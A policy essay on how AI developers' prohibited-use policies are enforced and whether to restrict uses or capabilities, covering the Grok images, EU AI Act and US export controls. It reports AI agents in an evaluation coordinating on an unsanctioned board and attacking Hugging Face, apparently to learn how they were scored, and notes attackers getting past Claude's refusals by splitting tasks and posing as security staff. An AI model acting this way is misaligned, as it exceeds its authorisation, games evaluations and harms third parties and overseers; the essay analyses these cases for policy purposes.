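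An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nude images took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the ones it had. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found manipulated sexual images of eight, all women. They argue that the Digital Services Act puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of this material is on small sites, often outside the EU. Vergnolle's objection is persuasive for Grok, which was part of a very large platform, but weaker for a small site running a downloaded model. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too.

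All these authorities are enforcing public law, not xAI's policy, against the company. Under that policy, the company would have had a claim only against its users.

### What a developer can enforce

A developer that runs its own model can screen requests before they reach the model, train the model to refuse prohibited ones, and screen outputs before they reach the user. It can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests and suspend or close accounts. The developer loses most of these options once somebody else runs the weights.

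| Measure | Developer runs the model | Somebody else runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screen requests and outputs | Yes | Only if the person running the model keeps the screening software |
| Train the model to refuse | Yes | Yes before release, but further training can undo it |
| Look for patterns across requests | Yes | No |
| Suspend or close an account | Yes | No, because there is no account |
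| Add a safeguard after an incident | Yes, for everyone at once | Only to copies whose owners choose to update |
| Sue for breach of the terms | Yes | Perhaps, if the developer can find the user and the terms hold up in court |

X could take its two technical measures in January only because it controlled the service. If people had run the same image editor on their own computers, X could not have charged for access or blocked a type of edit.

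Account bans work best against people who return. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps and posing as employees of a security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025 and spent ten days investigating, closing accounts as it identified them. Monitoring stopped the campaign where individual refusals had not, but only after the attackers had broken into a few of their targets.

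This kind of enforcement has drawbacks for other users. Klyman points out that developers have to watch people's conversations closely to enforce their policies, which puts privacy at risk if they protect the data badly. A strict filter also blocks legitimate work.

Hosting companies that run other developers' open-weight models could enforce rules that the original developers can't. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies do this. To satisfy all its suppliers with one policy, a cloud company would have to apply the strictest supplier's rule in each category to every model. Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce even their own policies across thousands of models.

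For models that people run privately, McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum for reporting violations, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks in its outputs. A fingerprint could show that a fake image came from a particular model, but not who made the image or whether the person in it had agreed, which are the facts that determine whether the use was forbidden.

### What companies disclose about enforcement

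Companies publish their rules far more readily than their enforcement records. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each, while IBM scored 95. The subjects companies disclosed least about included how people use the models after release and what effects that use has.

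The terms give little detail about enforcement. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services in their study mention automated filtering, but none describes how it works. Every service can suspend or terminate a user's access, but none specifies which violations lead to which penalty. Only four (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) offer the possibility of a human decision. Mistral's terms forbid customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law requires it.

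Misuse reports like Anthropic's are useful because they show methods that outsiders would not otherwise see, but they include only cases that the company caught and chose to publish. They don't show what share of violations the company detects, or how many innocent users it bans by mistake. A company that reports 50 networks of fake accounts may have better detection than one that reports five, or it may just have more abuse.

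Outsiders could count the Grok images only because Grok posted them in public. They can't do the same for the app or the website, where the same kind of request left no public trace. For most AI services, all use is private, so only the developer knows how often its model does what its list forbids.

### Would the restrictions hold up in court?

A licence is permission to do something that an owner could otherwise prevent. For software, the owner's power comes from copyright, which covers the code a programmer writes. Model weights are numbers that an automated training process produces, and it is doubtful that they have the human author that copyright law requires. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and a condition attached to that permission has no force under copyright law.

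In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Lemley conclude that model weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable in the United States. A developer could still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law can override state contract claims that would recreate copyright protection where none exists. They also observed that developers had suspended accounts but had never gone to court for damages or an injunction over a violation of their terms of use. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

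A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose a company releases an image model under a licence that forbids impersonation and requires modified versions to keep its restrictions. A hobbyist retrains the model and uploads it without the licence. A small firm builds an app on the hobbyist's version, and one of the app's customers fakes a photograph of a neighbour. That customer has agreed only to the app's terms. The original company might have a claim against the hobbyist for dropping the restrictions, but the hobbyist didn't harm the neighbour.

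Even if copyright applies, it is unclear who may enforce an inherited clause. Klyman also notes that the restrictions may not extend to other software that only receives the model's output.

Restrictions often disappear as models are passed along. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences through 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When developers built a model into an application, they removed restrictive terms in 35.5% of cases by releasing the result under a permissive licence. That figure covers restrictive terms in general, so the share for bans on harmful uses could be higher or lower.

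Missing licences add to the problem. About 62% of the Hugging Face models in McDuff and colleagues' 2025 study had no licence. Many of those may never have had restrictions. But when someone retrains a restricted model and uploads it without a licence, the next person can't learn about the restrictions from the new model's page.

### Do people comply anyway?

Licence terms that a court might not uphold can still change behaviour, because cautious companies tend to follow them. Klyman adds that most users have no interest in generating prohibited content.

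Neither point helps much against anonymous people who want the forbidden result. The people who asked Grok for sexual images were already breaking its rules, and in some cases the law, on a public website. X warned them of consequences, but image creation fell only after the company restricted access to the tool.

A high compliance rate can also be misleading. If 99.9% of a service's 80 million users obeyed a rule, 80,000 people would still be breaking it. That would be a remarkable success for a rule against plagiarism, but a large failure for a rule against a harm that takes one person a few seconds to cause and stays with the victim for years.

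### Who bears the responsibility?

Klyman argues that acceptable use policies shift responsibility for risky uses from developers to users. Meta's Llama licences also require users to indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Klyman compares this to social media companies that blame the people who post harmful material while their own algorithms spread it.

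Users are sometimes badly placed to carry that responsibility. A ban on self-harm content makes much more sense for someone who wants to spread it than for a person in crisis who asks a chatbot for help, since the person in crisis is both the rule-breaker and the victim.

Pandit and colleagues object more generally that the terms hold users responsible for the whole output, even though users control only the request. The output also depends on the model and on hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. If something forbidden appears, users can only reword the request, which may not work. Pandit and colleagues cite X's response to the Grok images as an example of a company assigning all responsibility to users.

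The Grok case is one of the weaker examples of an unfair burden on users. Somebody who uploads a stranger's photograph and asks for her clothes to be removed knows what the output will be and deserves blame for that picture. But the company is the obvious party to hold responsible for the number of such pictures. One technical block on 14 January changed the results for every user of Grok's account, which no number of individual suspensions could have done.

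The terms also don't bind anyone outside the contract. The woman in the photograph never agreed to xAI's policy, so a clause that makes users liable doesn't prevent her from suing the company. Vergnolle mentions a lawsuit alleging that xAI failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails". That allegation concerns what the company built, so the list's rules for users wouldn't affect it.

### "All lawful use": Anthropic and the Pentagon

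A powerful customer can also demand the removal of a restriction set by a private company. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic's models to be available for "all lawful use", including in classified environments. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work, but Anthropic kept both bans in its policy.

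In the test of fit, a customer with permission for all lawful uses has an empty P, because the only remaining restriction is the catch-all. Whether that matters depends on how much harm the law allows. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls lawfulness a "floor" in *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026). An agency may lawfully buy several datasets about Americans, and a capable model could then link them to infer who knows whom and what they might be planning. The result could come close to the surveillance that Anthropic's clause was meant to prevent.

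The department has a serious argument. In a democracy, elected officials and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier has no such mandate. Commanders also need to know that a supplier's objections won't make a tool unavailable during an operation. But Anthropic's position doesn't require a veto over military policy, because a company can decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. FAS also points out that the developers still lack mature ways of testing their models for high-stakes national security work.

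FAS also warns that a company's red lines are mostly signalling unless enforceable technical and contractual safeguards support them. Enforcement is especially hard in classified work, where a developer may be unable to see what its customer asks the model to do. Account monitoring, the main way to enforce an ordinary policy, would then be of little use, and the developer would have to rely on the contract, on safeguards that work without its supervision, or on the customer's word.

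So far, the dispute shows that a developer can keep a restriction if it is willing to lose business. Anthropic's refusal controls what its own models do for the department, but the department can look for another supplier with looser terms or run open-weight models that have none. OpenAI responded to the same kind of customer in the opposite way in 2024, when it deleted its ban on "military and warfare". The designation did not end all cooperation between Anthropic and the government. In June, they worked together on deciding who would get early access to Mythos.

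### Harm that no user requested

In all these cases, a person wanted the forbidden result, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation although nobody had asked them to. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

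OpenAI's policy forbids users from breaking into other people's computers, but no user was behind the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its own agents, and none of its staff told them to attack. It had no customer account to suspend, and closing an agent's session would have stopped that agent without changing how the next copy of the model behaved. In AISI's evaluation the same year, agents also acted against real people and organisations without authorisation.

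Similarly, a ban on hacking can't guide a customer who never intended to hack anyone but whose agent breaks into a computer to finish a harmless task. Developers can reduce this risk through training, tighter isolation and monitoring that stops an agent while it is working. These are duties for whoever builds or runs the system, and a prohibited-use list contains none of them. California relied on public law instead when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Los Angeles Times* (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court will have to examine what OpenAI knew about its agents and what it did to contain them.

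## When does it make sense to restrict uses, and when capabilities?

Government prohibitions on general-purpose AI usually target uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Prohibitions there address how people use a system nearly four times as often as what it can do. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

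That count is weak evidence that use rules work better. Many of the twenty had little choice, because a government can punish a user on its own territory far more easily than it can license a company based abroad.

### The case for restricting uses

The same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use phishing as an example in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology. A phishing email might remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as legitimate emails often do. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it, so the model can't avoid writing phishing emails without refusing to write emails at all.

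Disinformation is similar. Someone can ask a model for an accurate summary of several news stories and then add misleading context themselves, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to them.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that the further a rule applies from the harm, the less its enforcer knows about the circumstances and the blunter the rule has to be. A model's detailed knowledge of virology could help someone develop a weapon or a vaccine. A company that runs an AI application is closer to its users, so it can forbid political advertisements without restricting political speech in general.

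Blunt restrictions on capabilities burden people who mean no harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) supports some capability restrictions but gives examples of how badly they can work. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A filter against violent pictures could also miss a request for a horse lying "in a puddle of red liquid". Anderljung and Hazell expected such filters to raise many more false alarms than correct ones. Classifiers have improved since 2023, but they still can't detect what a user plans to do with a picture.

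Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to protect the targets of attacks. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing messages no matter who wrote them. They also argue that a developer can judge an account more easily than a single request, because an account may have made hundreds of requests and an analyst can wait to see whether an attack follows. Both points favour use rules if somebody is monitoring the accounts.

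Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual material involving children, which they want models to refuse to make because it is harmful however it is used. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They still think blocking all nudes is worthwhile for a developer, because losing harmless nudes is a much smaller loss than losing all emails.

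That is a large concession, because it replaces a claim about what safety is with one about trade-offs, which differ from case to case. Cullen (2024) replied along those lines in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

Part of the essay is also out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an analysis that found open models added little risk in cybersecurity. That conclusion was reasonable in 2024, but it is hard to maintain now that models can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. Their point about context still holds, since a security tester and a criminal may want the same exploit.

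### The case for restricting capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell argue for restricting a capability when later measures would not work well enough, the potential harm is great, and the capability can be restricted without affecting too many legitimate users. One of their cases is MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs and normally penalises those likely to be toxic. In 2021, two researchers reversed that setting by swapping a 1 and a 0. Within a few hours, a 2015 laptop had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

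Nobody can protect every public place against every poison, and prosecuting an attacker afterwards comes too late for the victims. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest that developers keep models that can generate toxic molecules on their own computers, filter out molecules above a set toxicity, and log who asked for what. Researchers working on antidotes could apply for an exemption.

A determined person could build another MegaSyn, since the two researchers built it from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell answer that it still helps to reduce the number of people able to do harm. They think controls on chemicals and on the companies that synthesise them probably matter more, since a toxin on a list has to be made before it can hurt anyone. Those controls also restrict capabilities, though not those of an AI model.

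A use rule has little effect on someone who has already decided to break it. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment, and that courts need a defendant they can reach. An anonymous attacker or a foreign intelligence service may have little reason to fear being caught or taken to court.

Some harms also happen too fast to stop or can't be undone. An attack on a power grid may be over before any authority reacts, and if a fake video misleads voters in the last two days of a campaign, nobody can rerun the election. Curl and Rozenshtein add that prevention is fairer to victims. Developers pay for it initially and usually pass the cost on to their customers. When the law applies only after the harm, victims bear the loss first and then have to seek compensation, which can be slow and expensive.

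Schwab and colleagues give a more practical reason. A model gets its abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, but no single product reveals them all. A health regulator that sees only a hospital's chatbot has no reason to find out whether the underlying model can attack computer networks.

Restricting capabilities also has a political drawback, because someone must usually have the power to decide who may have them. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences instead wherever possible. For biology, they suggest better ventilation and faster vaccine development, and for software, using AI to find and repair flaws. They accept that this is not an option for some threats, such as nuclear weapons. Biological weapons fall somewhere in between, because ventilation and vaccines would reduce the damage from an attack but take years to put in place.

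### A comparison with invented numbers

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

Value ratio = total harm from misuse / total benefit from legitimate use

Targetedness ratio = share of the harm prevented / share of the benefit lost

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys. (At one point they define the targetedness ratio the other way up, but their formula and their examples need it in this form.)

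Their measure compares a restriction with doing nothing. To compare a capability rule with a use rule, we should count only the harm that the use rule would leave. Let H be the expected harm if nobody stopped any misuse, and d the share of misuse that the developer detects in time to prevent the harm. Let B be the benefit lost if every legitimate user lost access, and a the share of them who do. If the capability rule stops all misuse, then:

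Cost of the use rule = H × (1 − d)

Cost of the capability rule = B × a

All the figures in the next table are invented. In the medical case, the misuse is a business selling unsupervised diagnoses to patients. In the weapons case, it is an attack with a pathogen, and the legitimate users are researchers who need detailed help with dangerous viruses.

| | Medical advice | Weapons help |
|---|---|---|
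| Legitimate users | 1,000,000, each gaining €20 | 10,000, each gaining €2,000 |
| Benefit lost if all lose access (B) | €20 million | €20 million |
| Misuse in a year | 200 businesses, each doing €10,000 of harm | A 1% chance of one attack doing €100 billion of harm |
| Expected harm with no rule (H) | €2 million | €1 billion |
| Share detected in time (d) | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of the use rule | €1 million | €100 million |
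| Cost of the capability rule if all lose access | €20 million | €20 million |

For medical advice, the use rule is far better, even though the developer detects only half the misuse. The capability rule would be better only if it shut out fewer than 5% of legitimate users. If the developer detected no misuse, that threshold would rise only to 10%.

For weapons help, the capability rule costs less, even though it denies every researcher access and the use rule catches nine attackers in ten. The use rule would be cheaper only if the developer detected more than 98% of misuse in time. If attackers got past the capability rule 5% of the time, its cost would rise to €70 million, still less than the use rule's €100 million.

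The weapons result depends heavily on the 1% chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. If the chance were one in 10,000, H would be €10 million, and spending €20 million to prevent an attack would make no sense. People who disagree about capability rules for biology often disagree about this number, and they can't resolve that disagreement by testing a model.

The choice also depends on what other models are available. Suppose attackers could get nine-tenths of the help from a model they can download. Restricting this model's capabilities would prevent only €100 million of expected harm. A use rule with 90% detection would leave €10 million of that harm, making it cheaper than the restriction, at €20 million. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of comparison, which they call marginal risk. Its drawback, as with gpt-oss, is that risk can build up from one release to the next.

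The comparison also leaves out people who rely on wrong medical advice. A capability rule to protect them would set a minimum level of ability instead of a maximum.

Developers could at least estimate d for their own services, but their misuse reports leave it out.

### How EU law combines the two

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule, and they start to apply on different dates. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the July 2026 amendments.

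| Part of the Act | What brings a system under it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | Mainly what the system is for or how people use it | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | The model's generality | 2 August 2025 |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | The model's capabilities or impact | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | The system's purpose, or what it can do without adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
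| Duties for listed high-risk uses (Annex III) | The use | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products (Annex I) | The product | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's duties based on capability already apply, but most of its rules on high-risk uses won't apply for another year. That order is partly accidental. The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were late.

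According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, Article 51 of the EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Its criteria for doing so include how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use, although in April 2026 the Commission described its thinking on AI agents as only preliminary.

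Under *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order corrections. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

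*Annex XI* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act also requires developers to include their AUP in the technical file for any general-purpose model, not only those with systemic risk. The file must list the modality of the model's inputs and outputs as a separate item. For models with systemic risk, it must also include evaluation results.

That file holds the list of prohibited uses (P in the test of fit) and, for the most capable models, evidence of what the model can do (C). An official could compare the two to find clauses that don't apply and capabilities that no clause covers. But the annex doesn't require the developer to make that comparison or explain any mismatch.

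Companies that build products on the model receive less information. *Annex XII*, as the European Commission publishes it, entitles them to the acceptable-use policy and the modality of the model's inputs and outputs, but doesn't mention evaluation results. A firm that builds a tutoring app therefore learns which uses are prohibited but not how well the model could perform them.

### A ban that depends on capability and safeguards

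The newest prohibition combines the two approaches most closely. The EU added it to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing the spread of "nudification" apps. It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material.

A company may not put a system on the market in either of two situations:

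- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- The system's design, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A user breaks the ban only if they use the system to make such material. An illustrator who draws landscapes with a badly protected image generator has not broken the ban, although the company that released the generator may have.

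The regulation restricts the release of systems that have the underlying ability but lack safeguards, and it lets companies develop the ability itself. This avoids much of the bluntness that Narayanan and Kapoor object to, because an image generator can stay on the market if its safeguards work. It also avoids the main weakness of an AUP, because the duty falls on the company and doesn't depend on users keeping a promise.

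Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A company therefore has to keep its safeguards current as the technology changes, without being sure in advance that a regulator will accept them. For open-weight models, the corrective measures expected of a company depend on how it released the model, and the regulation doesn't specify how much the company must do after people have downloaded the weights.

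The ban also does not cover partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity. Many of the bikini edits that Grok posted in January would therefore fall outside it, although they would violate the current policy of xAI's successor. A private list can go further than the law because a company can forbid legal conduct on its own service.

### Pre-release testing and export controls in the United States

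The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also contains both kinds of rule. On the use side, it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

On the capability side, the executive order sets up a classified process for testing how well models can hack. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order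 states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic took the models off the market.

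Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both argue that the order created a licensing system in all but name. Just Security points out that the order cites no law allowing mandatory approval, and expects courts to block any attempt to require approval without such a law. Export controls gave the government a different legal route, since the Commerce Department already had powers over exports.

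The Trump administration reportedly finished a voluntary AI testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

It makes sense to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer who had seen the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions might help attackers. Secrecy about the consequences of a score is much harder to justify. A developer that doesn't know what follows from a high score can't plan a release, and the public can't tell whether the government restricted a model because of its abilities or because of a quarrel with its maker. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". A use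 rule with secret consequences would be just as objectionable, but a rule is easier to publish when it describes conduct instead of a classified score.

Two states have been more open to regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents or face civil penalties. California's law applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

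### What should a capability rule measure?

Laws use training computation as a stand-in for ability because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model, but the connection is getting weaker. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If California counts operations as Kaplan does, its definition misses some of the world's most capable models.

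The EU's training-compute threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate models below it. But any fixed threshold becomes a worse measure of ability as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute after about 15 months.

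OpenAI has proposed measuring the model instead. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that their suggested measure, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

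To calculate perplexity, testers give a model a text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p1 to pN:

Perplexity = (1 / (p1 × p2 × ... × pN))^(1/N)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

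Perplexity has advantages as a measure. It takes little compute to calculate, and nobody has to guess in advance which dangers matter. It can also distinguish between strong models that have all completed every task in a hacking test.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the question, but raised three objections:

- **It misses much of what makes models capable.** An agent may get better at planning a long task or using software without getting any better at predicting text.
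- **It is easy to game.** A developer could, for instance, make a model predict the test texts badly while leaving its other skills intact.
- **It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.** That method can raise ability without lowering perplexity. It can also reward a model for reaching a goal in ways its developer never intended.

The explanations after each objection are illustrations, but the objections are persuasive, especially for agents. More fundamentally, perplexity is a single measure of general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they help with a pathogen or a forged photograph. Perplexity might help companies agree on how fast to advance, but they would still need separate tests to decide which uses to restrict.

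### When the ability comes from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues argue that rules based on the model alone will become less effective because people can make a model more capable after its release. In one of their examples, a Qwen model with about four billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers had it generate many answers and repeatedly combine them. A threshold designed for large models would not have applied to it.

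In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) makes the same criticism of the law. The EU's computation threshold doesn't count the computation used to run a model, and neither did the American reporting rule of 2023, which the government has since revoked. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer and make repeated attempts. This hundredfold gap is hypothetical, but even a much smaller one would undermine a fixed threshold.

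Goemans and colleagues want to add rules for the systems that companies build on models, for the companies themselves, for how people delegate work to agents, and for cloud providers.

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the time of use, and judged that 15 rely on technology already deployed commercially. Ansari rated none of them adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Retraining a model also removes the controls built into it. The ratings are one person's judgement, though a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven they checked.

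These proposals also make restricting capabilities more like restricting uses. To find out how much ability a customer has added, a developer or cloud company has to look at what the customer is building and running. This raises the same problems as enforcing a use rule, including the intrusion on privacy. A capability rule based on tests before release avoids that intrusion, but it will miss more as more of the ability comes from outside the model.

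### Access that depends on who the user is

If a model can't tell a security tester from a criminal, its developer can check who the user is. Anderljung and Hazell suggested that developers compare customers with lists of known scammers and sanctioned organisations, as banks do. Anthropic and OpenAI now go further and reserve some capabilities for organisations they have verified.

In the invented weapons example, if vetting lets 80% of the 10,000 researchers keep their access, the loss of legitimate benefit falls from €20 million to €4 million, a saving of €16 million. But the expected harm is €1 billion, so each percentage point of that harm that approved users cause costs €10 million. Vetting is therefore worth having only if it lets through less than 1.6% of the harm. For medical advice, letting through the same share would cost almost nothing, but there would be little point in checking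 a million people to prevent so little harm.

Vetting users makes sense for capabilities that few people legitimately need, and it has to be strict when the potential harm is extreme. Even then, a user's identity is an imperfect guide to their intentions. An employee of an approved laboratory may be the attacker, or a thief may use the employee's account. Developers therefore still need to monitor approved users, perhaps more closely than others because their accounts can be used to do more damage.

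Vetting also requires somebody to decide who counts as trustworthy, a problem the example leaves out. Large companies and well-known universities can prove who they are and show that they have good security. An independent researcher or a small hospital in a poor country may have just as good a reason to use the model but no easy way to prove it. Nationality is a particularly crude test, as the June action against Anthropic's models showed. When a government chooses the approved users, it also gains influence over which firms get the best tools first.

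Checking who uses a model gets harder as use becomes more automated. Ansari notes that a cloud company can identify the few large customers who rent computers to train a model, but requests to use a model arrive in huge numbers, often from other software. The customer who passed the check may run an app with thousands of users, and the model's developer may know nothing about them.

Other mixed designs leave access alone and make misuse easier to trace. For example, a developer can log outputs or put an invisible watermark in pictures so that an investigator can later find their source. Anderljung and Hazell like such measures because they burden honest users very little. In the comparison above, these measures raise d, the share of misuse detected in time, without raising a, the share of legitimate users who lose access. They work well for fraud and fake images, where tracing one offender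 can prevent the next offence, but are much less useful against an attack that only has to succeed once.
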